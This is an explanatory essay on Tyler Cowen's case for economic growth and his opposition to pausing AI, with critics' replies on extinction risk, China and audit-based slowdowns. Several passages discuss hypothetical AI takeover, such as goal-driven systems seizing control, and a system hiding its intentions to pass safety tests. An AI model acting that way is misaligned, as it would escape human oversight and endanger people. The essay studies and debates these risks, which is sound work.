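# Tyler Cowen on economic stagnation and the risk of AI catastrophe

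## What does Cowen mean by stagnation, and why does growth matter so much?

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University and co-author of Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog. He holds that sustained economic growth has overriding moral weight, and he argued in a March 2023 essay that fear of human extinction does not justify holding back artificial intelligence.

Four terms come up constantly in that dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an *existential risk* as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential (quoted in Riedener, 2021, *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*). *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its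 developers and users intend. A *pause* is a deliberate halt to the development of more capable AI models, whether voluntary or required by law.

Cowen had made most of his argument before he turned to AI. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), he argued that American progress had slowed, and in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he argued that such a slowdown is a moral disaster.

### The slowdown after 1973

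The Great Stagnation is Cowen's name for the slowdown in innovation and median income growth in the United States since about 1973. He argues that Americans had lived off "low-hanging fruit" since colonial times and had used up most of it. Lindsey, in *Not so stagnant*, a review of Cowen's book, lists the fruit: free land, technological breakthroughs and "smart but uneducated kids". A country can't repeat these gains once it has settled its frontier, brought electricity to its houses, and schooled the clever children whose parents never had the chance. In Cowen's account, fossil fuels and machines gave people cars, planes and powerful factories, but cars could then improve only so much, and further growth depended on the next big breakthrough.

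His main evidence is the income of the median American family, which kept rising after 1973 but more slowly than between 1945 and 1973. Cowen wrote that if the earlier rate had continued, the median family would have been earning over $90,000 by the time of the book, a figure quoted in a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A blogger's review, Bayesian Investor's *The Great Stagnation* (2018), gives the shortfall as 50 percent, which implies an actual income of around $60,000. Growth only about 1.1 percentage points slower, too small a difference to notice in any one year, would produce a gap of that size over the 38 years from 1973 to 2011.

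The Cato reviewer objected that GDP per head grew fairly healthily after 1973, and that the median family would have done much better had its income kept pace. Some of the missing $30,000 may therefore reflect who received the gains more than how fast new inventions arrived. Cowen can reply that productivity growth slowed at about the same time as median wage growth, which distribution alone doesn't explain.

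The more common objection is that the statistics miss the progress. Carson (2012), in a review of the book also titled *The Great Stagnation*, argued that faster technological change itself lowers measured growth and income. Jon Baskin, interviewing Cowen for the magazine *The Point* in January 2023, asked whether the statistics miss the benefits of the internet. Cowen replied that Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, had added estimates of the internet's unpriced benefits to the productivity figures, and that they close a third of the gap "if you're lucky". That is a good answer about the internet, but it leaves open how much the figures miss elsewhere, such as in medicine.

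Cowen has since declared the stagnation over. In July 2020, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Tyler Cowen*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the inventiveness of the big technology companies had changed his mind. He said "Not at all" and that education, health care, government and most services were still stuck, though he had hopes for biomedicine. By January 2023 he told Baskin that the "era of relative stagnation is now over", after some forty years, and gave mRNA vaccines, large language models and green energy as reasons. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast interview he dated the improvement in many fields to roughly the previous four years. So when he wrote about AI and extinction in March 2023, he already thought the United States had escaped stagnation, and the concern was now to avoid falling back into it. He expects another plateau eventually.

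### From wealth to a moral rule

In a 2019 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Cowen summarized why he thinks a percentage point of growth carries so much moral weight. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* collects the essay and an exchange between Cowen and three critics.

Cowen starts from a problem that has long troubled economists. Nearly every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, so it is hard to call any of them an improvement. He looks for a comparison in which one side is clearly better overall, and finds it in large differences of wealth. For example, life in Denmark today is better for virtually everyone than life in Denmark in 1930. If that is right, we can endorse whatever choices lead to the much wealthier society.

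Cowen's measure of wealth, which he calls "Wealth Plus", includes GDP as well as leisure, the condition of the environment and other goods without a market price. A second Cato Institute reviewer objected that people will never agree on how to combine these goods, and cited Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Cowen thinks such disagreements hardly matter when one society's standard of living is three to five times another's, though this is not much help when the gap is small.

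Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. Cowen writes that if an economy raises its growth rate by two percentage points, its income in 55.5 years will be three times what it would otherwise have been. The figure is exact if the economy would otherwise not have grown, since 1.02^55.5 = 3.00. For an economy that speeds up from 2 to 4 percent, the multiple is slightly lower: (1.04/1.02)^55.5 = 2.94. A two-point increase is very large for a rich country, but Cowen presents it as realistic for emerging economies. He also writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly per year from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended the period with Mexico's standard of living. Over 120 years, one point compounds to a factor of about 3.3, so Americans would have had less than a third of their actual income.

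Tripling people's income does not triple their wellbeing. Cowen concedes that a utilitarian, who counts only welfare, has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth once people are comfortable. His stronger case for growth depends on his pluralism, the view that creativity, discovery, beauty and tolerance have value of their own and that richer societies produce more of them. A reader who doesn't share that view should give growth in rich countries much less weight than he does.

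All this lies decades off, so how much it counts today depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a benefit counts for less because it comes later. Cowen accepts discounting for money, which a firm could invest in the meantime, but he follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in wanting a rate of about zero for wellbeing. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he told Wiblin, then director of research at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that at 5 or 7 percent a nickel today can outweigh the existence of the entire world some hundreds of years from now. The order of magnitude is right, since at 7 percent $100 trillion, very roughly a year of world output, shrinks to less than five cents in a little over 520 years. Cowen also argues that if astronauts travelled at close to the speed of light and came home in the distant future,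 having aged very little, nobody would think their welfare mattered less because of the ship's speed.

The discount rate need not be exactly zero. In Cato Unbound, Cowen argues only that the chance of a much better and lasting future should have decisive weight in present choices.

Cowen therefore argues that we should maximize the rate of sustainable economic growth, meaning growth that can continue for a very long time without undermining itself. He wants people to follow this as a rule rather than reconsider it case by case, because every exception leaves later generations much worse off. He also thinks the goal is large enough to be worth pursuing even though we can't predict the future. Stopping at a traffic light can change which children are conceived and so alter history, but he considers such effects "froth" compared with a much richer civilization, and good institutions are useful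 across many possible futures.

Cowen limits the rule with human rights, which he treats as absolute or nearly so. One may not torture babies to raise GDP, for example. He says little about how far rights extend, and beyond such clear cases he calls them a placeholder.

### Can one life replace another?

The philosopher Agnes Callard, one of the three critics in Cato Unbound, criticized Cowen's short passage about old age. Cowen wants societies to spend less on the elderly and more on the young, partly because a new life makes up for some of the value lost when another ends, "at least in utility terms". Callard replied that utility is then the wrong measure. She argued that a human being, unlike a house, can't be replaced by another, because a person has what Kant called a dignity and not a price.

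Cowen replied that if the values of different lives can't be compared, nobody can rank one state of society above another, yet governments must still choose. If they can be compared, he argued, compounding growth determines which state is better. Callard denied that choosing requires comparing the value of lives. She reads her students' one-page outlines but refuses to read their drafts, and she does this without judging whose mind is worth more. She asks what she owes each student, and thinks a government could ask the same question about medical care.

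She seems to have the stronger argument on medical care. It's less clear that her answer applies to the case for growth, which compares whole societies over generations. Asking what we owe each person gives little guidance on how much the living should give up for the unborn. But Cowen's argument depends on the idea that gains to later people can make up for losses to different people now, and he defends that idea mainly by pointing out how hard it would be to do without it.

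### What "sustainable" demands

In the same passage, Cowen writes that losing a civilization that nothing will replace is a much greater tragedy than losing one that gives way to another. He therefore does not advocate growth at any risk. When Wiblin asked why he stressed the growth rate over making sure that it never falls to zero, Cowen said that sustainability was already in the formula: "If it's going to go to zero, you're knocked out of the box." Earlier drafts of *Stubborn Attachments* had much more on existential risk. Cowen spent years cutting that material because other authors had begun to cover the subject, but said he had not repudiated any of it.

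Cowen mostly expects growth and safety to go together. Poor societies get conquered, or can't cope with drought, and better institutions help on both counts. Eli Dourado, another of the Cato Unbound critics, asked about cases where the two conflict, such as a gamble with an even chance of tripling the world's wealth or destroying civilization. On average, that gamble would increase wealth by 50 percent. Cowen answered that he puts "special weight on the costs of extinction" and would refuse to play double or nothing with the galaxy even at 51 to 49 in his favor. He also admitted that the book has no solution for real conflicts between growth and safety. It therefore gives no figure for how much growth a given reduction in risk is worth, which people would need in a dispute over AI.

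Cowen was also wary of new technology. He told Wiblin that people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried" about genetic engineering that might redesign human personality. Civilization was doing tolerably well by historical standards, so he thought a disruption possibly bigger than nuclear weapons called for more worry than cheering. But he doubted that the technology could be controlled, because parents would go abroad or to a black market. He was equally doubtful about retreating to a simpler society. "We can't just slam the brakes on the car", he said, because even if a quiet society of hobbits would save the world from nuclear war, getting there would take brutal totalitarians.

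### How long civilization has left

Cowen put the chance that humanity and any successor will be gone within a hundred years at "extremely small". Within a thousand he saw at least a 10 percent chance of collapse, by which he meant a return to poverty and roving violent bands, with some people still alive. Under Bostrom's definition, such a collapse is existential only if it's permanent. Two years later he recalled to Patel a half-joking estimate of "another good 700 or 800 years", and in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Tyler Cowen* he made 700 or 800 years the best case. These estimates are hard to reconcile. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 percent chance of collapse per thousand years means civilization lasts about 9,500 years on average, whereas an average of 750 years means a 74 percent chance of collapse within the thousand. "At least 10 percent" is technically consistent with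 74 percent, and he was estimating off the top of his head. Throughout, the cause he has in mind is war, which he considers unlikely in any given year but close to certain over a long enough period.

Cowen told Patel that his argument for growth works only if the time horizon is neither too short nor too long. If it's too short, growth has little time to compound. An extra percentage point of annual growth for thirty years leaves income only 35 percent higher than it would otherwise be, and Cowen accepts that if the end were near, people would have to fall back on plain moral duties. Over too long a horizon, so much depends on survival that "You just care about safety".

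The second problem is the serious one. The blog Applied Divinity Studies raised it in a long review of *Stubborn Attachments*, which Cowen excerpted in the Marginal Revolution post *The Moral Foundations of Progress* (2021). Suppose humanity has a 99 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and a 1 percent chance of lasting a million. The million-year case still accounts for about 91 percent of the expected years. Faster growth only makes a good future arrive a little sooner, while extinction prevents it. Cowen called the review excellent and didn't reply to its argument in the post. Elsewhere he has said that he doubts humans will ever settle other star systems, and that he distrusts arguments like Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweighs every other consideration. But his doubt still leaves a long future some chance, and he conceded to Wiblin that his own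 case for growth might be a Pascal's wager too. With a discount rate of zero, he needs something like his distrust of such wagers to keep safety from far outweighing growth.

### What stagnation costs

Cowen thinks stagnation lowers welfare and does political damage. He told Wiblin that if our ancestors a thousand years ago had settled for one percentage point less growth, everyone now would live in extreme poverty and die at around forty. On the political side, he thinks the slowdown after 1973 helped make the United States more pessimistic, and he expects slow growth to wreck the federal budget and squeeze out spending on science and defense. If American growth stopped altogether, he told Wiblin, he would expect many of the world's free countries to collapse, be conquered or lose their freedom. He links stagnation to extinction only indirectly, in that he thinks a society that innovates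 less is somewhat more likely to collapse in the long run. He has not estimated how much more likely.

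## Why does Cowen think fear of extinction is no reason to hold AI back?

Cowen told Baskin in January 2023 that he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world". He took up the subject in a short essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which he posted on Marginal Revolution on 27 March. The Free Press, an online magazine, reprinted it in May. In the essay, Cowen does not rebut any particular argument that AI will cause extinction, because he thinks it is a mistake to argue about the matter on those terms.

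### The argument of the essay

Cowen (2023) reasons roughly as follows:

1. Two conditions have held for as long as most living Americans can remember. The United States has dominated much of the world and its people have been fairly safe, and there has been no truly radical technological change. AI is ending the second condition, and events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end the first.
2. Nobody foresaw where earlier changes of this size would lead. The printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Anyone replaying history would still want it, and would still want fire.
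3. The right attitude to AI is therefore *radical agnosticism*. Nobody can foresee its long-run effects, so every specific scenario is unlikely. Extinction is a "distant possibility", but so is every other future.
4. Long arguments about the future make people too gloomy. Destroying is easier than creating, and a story of destruction is easier to tell ("boom!") than a story of how a changed world hangs together. The longer people reason from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they get.
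5. Carrying on as before is impossible. The old stability is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so radical uncertainty is coming anyway.
6. What remains to ask is whether people get something for their trouble. With AI they do: cheap and plentiful intelligence, help against other existential risks, and a longer period of American leadership.

He concludes that "we should take the plunge", and wonders whether a civilization that shrinks from more intelligence might perish anyway.

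Cowen supports work on alignment, as he would support work to improve any technology, and has paid for some of it through his grant program, Emergent Ventures. This fits the rest of the essay if engineers make AI safer by fixing faults as they appear, much as they did with cars, but it fits less well if the first serious fault could cause human extinction.

Even admirers objected to the first step. The economist Noah Smith called the essay very good but thought the world had already been going through radical technological change for over a decade (Smith, 2023). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, made a similar point about phones and the internet in an almost line-by-line reply to Cowen, and added that Covid had felt to him a lot like living through history. He also doubted that Americans owe much of their physical safety to their country's dominance, which matters for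 the fifth step. The end of that dominance might be very bad, but if most people would survive it, avoiding it is a poor reason to accept a risk of human extinction.

### Does uncertainty make extinction unlikely?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, criticized the third step within days. In his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accused Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. He called this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, then looked for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind.

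Perhaps Cowen was relying on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. No invention has ever killed everyone, so AI probably won't either. Alexander asks us to imagine an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. We would have no base rate for such visits and no idea what the ship would do, but we wouldn't conclude that it was harmless. AI also belongs to more than one class of similar cases. It is one of perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which wiped out humanity, and this suggests a risk near 0 percent. It may also be the latest case of a species producing a more intelligent successor. Alexander says this has happened about a dozen times among our ancestors and that the predecessor died out every time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.

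The fossil record is less clear than that, since some of those populations may have gradually evolved into their successors. But Alexander uses the example only to show that the choice of reference class largely determines the answer. Cowen compares AI to fire and the printing press without saying why it belongs in the same class.

Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander replies that anyone can make a possibility look unlikely by listing more alternatives to it. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in search of uranium, and a long enough list would push "they kill us all" below 1 percent. Such a list is informative only if its entries are about equally specific and equally likely. Alexander lastly considers that Cowen might treat extinction as having no chance until somebody proves otherwise. He compares this with early 2020,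 when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent and asked for Cowen's estimate, pointing out that a "distant possibility" could mean 1 percent or 33. The complaint was fair, but Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is shaky too. He writes that if you know nothing about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it a 50 percent chance. That works only if the possibilities are greeblic and not greeblic. Someone who thinks of greeblic as one color among ten would start at 10 percent. Ignorance alone doesn't support 50 percent any more than it supports 1 percent, so both men need another reason for their starting point.

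Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* on 30 March 2023 and called Alexander's post "a gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored his main point, that "this is all happening anyway", along with the question of China, and had no feel for historical reasoning. He also said Alexander hadn't considered that people may be unable to make AI safer until they have seen more of it. Cowen complained that the post left out Knightian uncertainty and Friedrich Hayek, the economist who held that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered through a society. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody can put odds on the outcomes the way they can with a roulette wheel.

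Some of this is right. Cowen expected AI to do a lot of harm and even more good, and never wrote that everything would be fine. Alexander's post also barely addresses his claim that AI is coming regardless. But Knightian uncertainty doesn't justify the third step. If nobody can put odds on AI's effects, nobody can call extinction unlikely. Nor is that uncertainty a reason to go ahead. One well-known rule for choosing without odds is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which favors caution. Hayek's work is more useful to Cowen as a reason to doubt that any government could steer AI well, but that is a different claim from saying the danger is small.

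Alexander replied again in a comment, which Mowshowitz summarized in his newsletter, *AI #6: Agents of Change* (2023). Alexander wanted to separate the question of how dangerous it would be to build a highly capable AI from the question of whether anyone can prevent it. He made a comparison with climate change, where China may keep burning coal and national security officials may care more about beating China, but neither fact reduces global warming, and people who kept pushing for emissions cuts achieved quite a lot. Mowshowitz thought the comparison was a little too favorable, because clean energy turned out to be nearly as cheap as dirty energy and safe AI may not be so convenient.

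Cowen might agree only up to a point that the questions should be kept separate, because knowing about a danger nobody can avert doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

That argument holds only if no one can change the odds. Mowshowitz answered it with an airplane analogy, which Cowen also brings up in the essay. If everyone on Earth would eventually have to board a plane that might not land, Mowshowitz would work on airplane safety rather than board it today. He accepted that AI was "very much out of the box" and had no hope of stopping GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, so he was arguing about how fast and how carefully to proceed.

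### One scenario or many?

Cowen treats extinction as one specific scenario among many, and so as unlikely. Mowshowitz's most important objection is that a great many different scenarios end with humans losing control of the future, and most of those end with humans dead. He thinks people will build systems that are smarter and faster than humans and easy to copy, and that somebody will give those systems goals. Because taking control is a good way to achieve almost any ambitious goal, he expects a system able to take control to do so, however much the details vary.

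He argues that people can sometimes foresee a broad result without foreseeing the details. Nobody at the first campfire could have predicted the steam engine, but someone might have correctly predicted that humans would use fire to master more and more of nature, at the expense of other animals. He also explains why AI may not turn out as well as past inventions did. The world suits humans because human intelligence has been shaping it without a rival. Fire and printing presses added to human power because they had no aims of their own, but an AI with its own aims might not add to it.

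Two forecasters can be equally uncertain about the details, and agree with Cowen that every specific scenario is unlikely, yet reach very different estimates of the risk of extinction. Suppose each imagines a hundred ways the arrival of AI more capable than humans could turn out, and gives each one a 1 percent chance. The first thinks that humans normally stay in charge of what they build, and finds that 5 of the hundred end in extinction, for a total risk of 5 percent. The second thinks that the more capable party normally ends up in charge, and finds that 80 do, for a total of 80 percent. A third person who can't tell which of them is right, and gives each an even chance, arrives at 42.5 percent. Agnosticism of this sort should raise an optimist's estimate and lower a pessimist's, but it doesn't bring everyone's down to a small number.

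So the dispute is mostly about what happens by default, and neither side has firmly established its assumption. Mowshowitz supports his partly by noting that most possible minds, and most possible arrangements of matter, would contain little that humans value. This is weak evidence, since companies don't pick AI systems at random from all possible minds. They train them on human writing and keep the ones customers find useful. His point about control is harder to answer. A mostly well-behaved system could still be dangerous if it were powerful enough and nobody could correct it, and we can learn little about that case from the history of the printing press.

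Cowen's fourth step is aimed at abstract reasoning, like Mowshowitz's, about machines that nobody had built. Cowen is right that a vivid disaster is easier to describe than a complicated success, and this is a good reason to distrust a long chain of argument. Mowshowitz replied that he hardly ever hears worried people reason as Cowen describes, concluding that a bad future is likely because a good one is hard to picture. Even if some do, that bias doesn't show how far off their belief is. It might justify lowering an estimate of 80 percent to 40, which would still be alarming.

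Cowen is also less agnostic than he sounds. He predicts in the same essay that AI's benefits will considerably outweigh its harms and that governments won't reach an international agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI whose work on alignment Cowen had praised, replied in For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* that Cowen had also thought recent AI progress unpredictable, and that the people who did predict it are the ones now worried. Their success is some evidence that they are right to worry, but not strong evidence, because it is easier to predict that a model will get better than to predict what it will do to the world.

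### Cowen's demand for a model

Within two weeks of the essay, in April 2023, Cowen made a different complaint on Marginal Revolution, that he could find no refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from AGI is high. He had asked GPT-4 for the leading one and took its answer to amount to "nothing, there is no such paper", and the people he asked gave him nothing better. He thought somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics if the chance of catastrophe were 99 percent, or even 30. He asked readers what they would infer from such a gap in any other field, though he added that it didn't prove the worriers wrong.

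Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, replied in the comments, and Cowen gave the reply its own post. Ngo agreed that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case, and had another of his own under review. But he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to establish that AGI seeking power against human wishes is a credible scientific hypothesis. He argued that people who accept this should make investigating it a priority, whether they put the chance at 10 percent or 90. That is a good argument for funding research, which Cowen already does. It is less persuasive as an argument for slowing AI down, because that would mean giving up much more, and the difference between 10 and 90 percent could then matter a great deal.

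Cowen repeated the demand in May on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to the show's summary, which Cowen reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of an uncertain risk. He said on the show that people could examine the models for Covid and climate change and test them against data. In some twenty years of serious discussion of AGI, he had found no model at all, only long online essays that pile up arguments and make readers more anxious.

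"No model at all" was too strong. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had written a long report that splits the path to catastrophe into steps, gives each a probability and multiplies them. According to the summary in *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, he estimated roughly a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, and a year later raised it to more than 10 percent. Cowen had looked at the report and said it was "not close to counting". His response is understandable, because the probabilities are Carlsmith's judgments and there is no data to test them against. Other researchers had modeled how quickly AI might automate the economy, but those models don't cover how AI might kill people.

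A few months after the podcast, Martin, Chrisman and Englander built software for their paper *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) that extends Carlsmith's method and puts explicit ranges on the uncertain quantities. They report that the people they discussed it with disagreed with some of its foundations and thought Carlsmith's structure leaned toward optimism, because it lets humanity survive if any single step on the path to disaster fails. One could as easily suppose that humanity survives only if several things all go right.

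The choice greatly affects the estimated risk. With four independent questions, each with an even chance of going well, the probability of disaster is about 6 percent (0.5^4) if disaster requires all four to go badly, but about 94 percent if survival requires all four to go well. Because the inputs are the same in both cases, the model can't settle the disagreement between Cowen and Mowshowitz about the default outcome. It does show exactly where they disagree, which is one of the things Cowen wanted from a model. The same discussants also wanted to give evidence from outside the model as much weight as its own estimates, and thought some of this evidence, including market interest rates, pointed to a lower risk.

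An economist might instead ask for a model of what AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AI systems themselves have reason to do, and of how their choices interact. Parts of that model seem feasible, but others may not be, for the same reason that nobody has a reliable equation for whether a government will decide to build nuclear weapons. Analysts of war use games and expert judgment for such questions, and Cowen has not explained why arguments about AI risk should have to meet a stricter standard.

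Cowen was still demanding peer review in late 2025. In that year's retrospective episode of Conversations with Tyler, he said that the worriers "still refuse" to go through it, that the burden of proof is on them, and that no one had answered his offer to referee papers for free. His producer, Jeff Holmes, asked why people in a fast-moving debate should have to take the slow academic route. Cowen said they should do both, and gave climate research as an example. He said close scrutiny there had upheld the claim that the planet is warming but had made the claim that the costs are going up look much weaker.

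This is a good case for peer review, but "refuse" is unfair, because philosophers have published papers in academic journals on how humanity might survive powerful AI by banning it, aligning it or reliably switching off dangerous systems. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner that the newsletter Faster, Please! discusses, covers scenarios of both extinction and economic growth. None of this work is the tested model that Cowen asked for in 2023.

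Cowen's demand for a paper also seems inconsistent with his essay. "No one can foresee those futures!" he wrote in March 2023, and if that is true, a model that predicts extinction deserves no more belief than a blog post that does. If a good enough model could change his mind, then the future is more predictable than radical agnosticism allows, and he would have to weigh the existing arguments on their merits, including the ones he declined to argue with.

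## Why does Cowen oppose a pause?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that governments would impose if the labs didn't agree to it quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

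In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, a Bloomberg column of 3 April, Cowen (2023) replied that a slowdown would politicize AI, damage American national security, and perhaps drive talented people out of some of the country's most innovative companies. He thought it would accomplish very little and might never end.

### Politics, time and talent

Cowen expected that even a voluntary pause would bring in regulators and Congress, and that politicians would then polarize the issue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who replied to Cowen the same month, expected AI to become a political issue anyway. He predicted on For Our Posterity that there would be much scarier demonstrations of AI. If a company could then only answer "probably not?" when people asked whether its superhuman system would go haywire, he thought they would obstruct the company and impose worse rules than it might otherwise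 have faced.

Events have supported Aschenbrenner on this. The companies never paused, and AI became a political issue anyway. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) describes how, in September 2026, Barack Obama was urging Democrats to focus on AI risk and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it.

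Cowen had a stronger argument that a delay would accomplish little, and Aschenbrenner agreed. He expected companies to spend the six months preparing their computers and algorithms for a bigger training run afterwards, so the pause would set AI back by much less than six months. He thought alignment research was going badly and a little more time wouldn't help it much. He also worried that raising the alarm over the models of 2023, which were not yet catastrophically dangerous, would make people less likely to believe later warnings, and that a pause would use up America's lead over China, which would then not be available later.

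Even Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and now advocates slowing down, thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

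But this objection gets weaker as models improve. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong, and believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Cowen complained that Scott Alexander ignored the possibility that people can't make AI safer until they have seen more of it. They have now seen much more of it, so Cowen's point has become a reason to take some time to make it safer.

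The talent drain is the least convincing of Cowen's worries. Researchers might well move abroad if the United States stopped alone, but the letter asked every laboratory to stop. Researchers also leave companies they think are moving too fast, as one Anthropic researcher publicly did in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He is advertising his own company, but caution plausibly attracts some researchers and repels others.

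### The race with China

Cowen's main reason for opposing a pause is national security. In his March 2023 essay, he asked why anyone would want to wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem when American companies were in the lead. He also saw little chance of international cooperation on AI, because governments couldn't revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

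Cowen brought up China again in a column that the Star Tribune ran after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. He listed the "need to outrace China" among his prior beliefs, along with the robustness of decentralized societies and the tendency of intellectuals to talk themselves into doom. He acknowledged that other people don't share these starting points.

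Aschenbrenner does share Cowen's concern about China. He wrote that AGI would be like having 100 million of the world's smartest researchers, who could be put to work on a bioweapon as easily as on a cure, and that it would effectively be the most powerful weapon ever built. He therefore wanted the United States to stay ahead and to be sure it could control AGI. He recalled Cold War stories in which stray geese nearly set off nuclear early-warning systems, and thought AI developers were in roughly the position of people building a nuclear arsenal while doubting their methods for aiming it. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 percent over twenty years.

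This is a strong reply because it holds even if Cowen is right about nearly everything in the rivalry. Winning a race to build a weapon does a country little good if the country can't control it. Cowen could answer that China would build an equally unreliable weapon and use it with fewer scruples. That is a reason not to stop building the weapon, but also to spend far more on controlling it.

Aschenbrenner proposed an equivalent of Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up Covid vaccines, for AI alignment. Billion-dollar efforts would recruit the best machine learning researchers to work on the problem. These efforts could be private, so nobody would have to wait for the government. Meanwhile, companies would let independent auditors examine each powerful model. The companies could continue development as long as the auditors found no catastrophic risk, but would promise not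 to release a model that was capable of catastrophic damage and failed its safety checks.

Cowen and Aschenbrenner both appealed to the pandemic. In the Star Tribune column, Cowen warned against trusting the wrong experts again. He argued that public health officials had put safety above everything else and neglected the downsides, and he thought AI researchers were no better qualified to judge what AI would do to society. He asked who was an expert in how multiple AI systems might check and balance one another, as human institutions do. He also complained that he heard no systematic cost-benefit analysis from the worried side that counted the cancers AI might cure or the asteroid it might help deflect, though he didn't offer such an analysis himself.

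Aschenbrenner took a different lesson from Covid. People kept arguing about how much to lock down, when vaccines could make the choice much less painful. He pointed out that Cowen had understood this well at the time, rejected the "let 'er rip" approach, and funded research through his program Fast Grants. He also recalled a German health minister who said on about 8 March 2020 that Covid was nothing to worry about, and on about 10 March that it was inevitable, both of which implied that there was nothing to do. This example is a fair warning about Cowen's argument that AI "is all happening anyway". But Cowen does support alignment work, and he and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about how much of it the danger calls for.

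However, more money may not produce a solution in time. Aschenbrenner allowed that a pause might become necessary and feasible at some later "crunch time", perhaps after an AI equivalent of 9/11 or once evaluators found credible evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

His argument against an international halt is also better than Cowen's list of failing institutions. He wrote that an arms agreement is stable if a country that cheats can't quickly gain a decisive advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, and a secret crash program would have changed little. AI is different because better chips and algorithms make powerful models cheaper every year, so if the leaders stopped, somebody else could soon overtake them.

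Cowen's examples show only that governments often fail to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear test ban in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, because it suited them both. China's cooperation on an AI slowdown would therefore depend on whether it suited China. Aschenbrenner noted that the Chinese Communist Party might well see AI as a threat to its grip on power.

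Evidence from 2026 on whether China would cooperate is mixed. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reported that China called the American companies' talk of slowing down a "Cold War tactic". However, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than an agreed slowdown, but it is more cooperation than Cowen thought possible in 2023.

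### What would end a pause?

Cowen's best question in the Bloomberg column was what kind of proof would allow AI progress to resume. Under the open letter's standard, it's hard to think of any. A system that hid its intentions might pass every test its developers could devise, so nobody was going to show within six months that an AI system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Temporary measures can also become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany began a three-month suspension of its plan to extend the lives of its nuclear reactors, and it closed the last of them in 2023.

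Other pauses have ended quickly. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists who met in Asilomar, California, the following February hadn't proved that the research was safe, but they agreed to replace the halt with rules that required stricter containment for more dangerous experiments.

A pause on AI could end similarly if it limited something that inspectors can measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In its example, a company that uses 64 percent of its computing power to make models more capable cuts this to 19 percent and gives the rest mostly to customers and safety work. Amodei's plan would place outside evaluators inside each company with access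 like an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Such an arrangement avoids much of Cowen's difficulty. The auditors only have to certify that a company is keeping to its limit, not that AI is safe, and governments can raise the limit gradually as safety work progresses. A law could expire on a fixed date unless legislators voted to renew it. Another option, which Lifland (2026) proposes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

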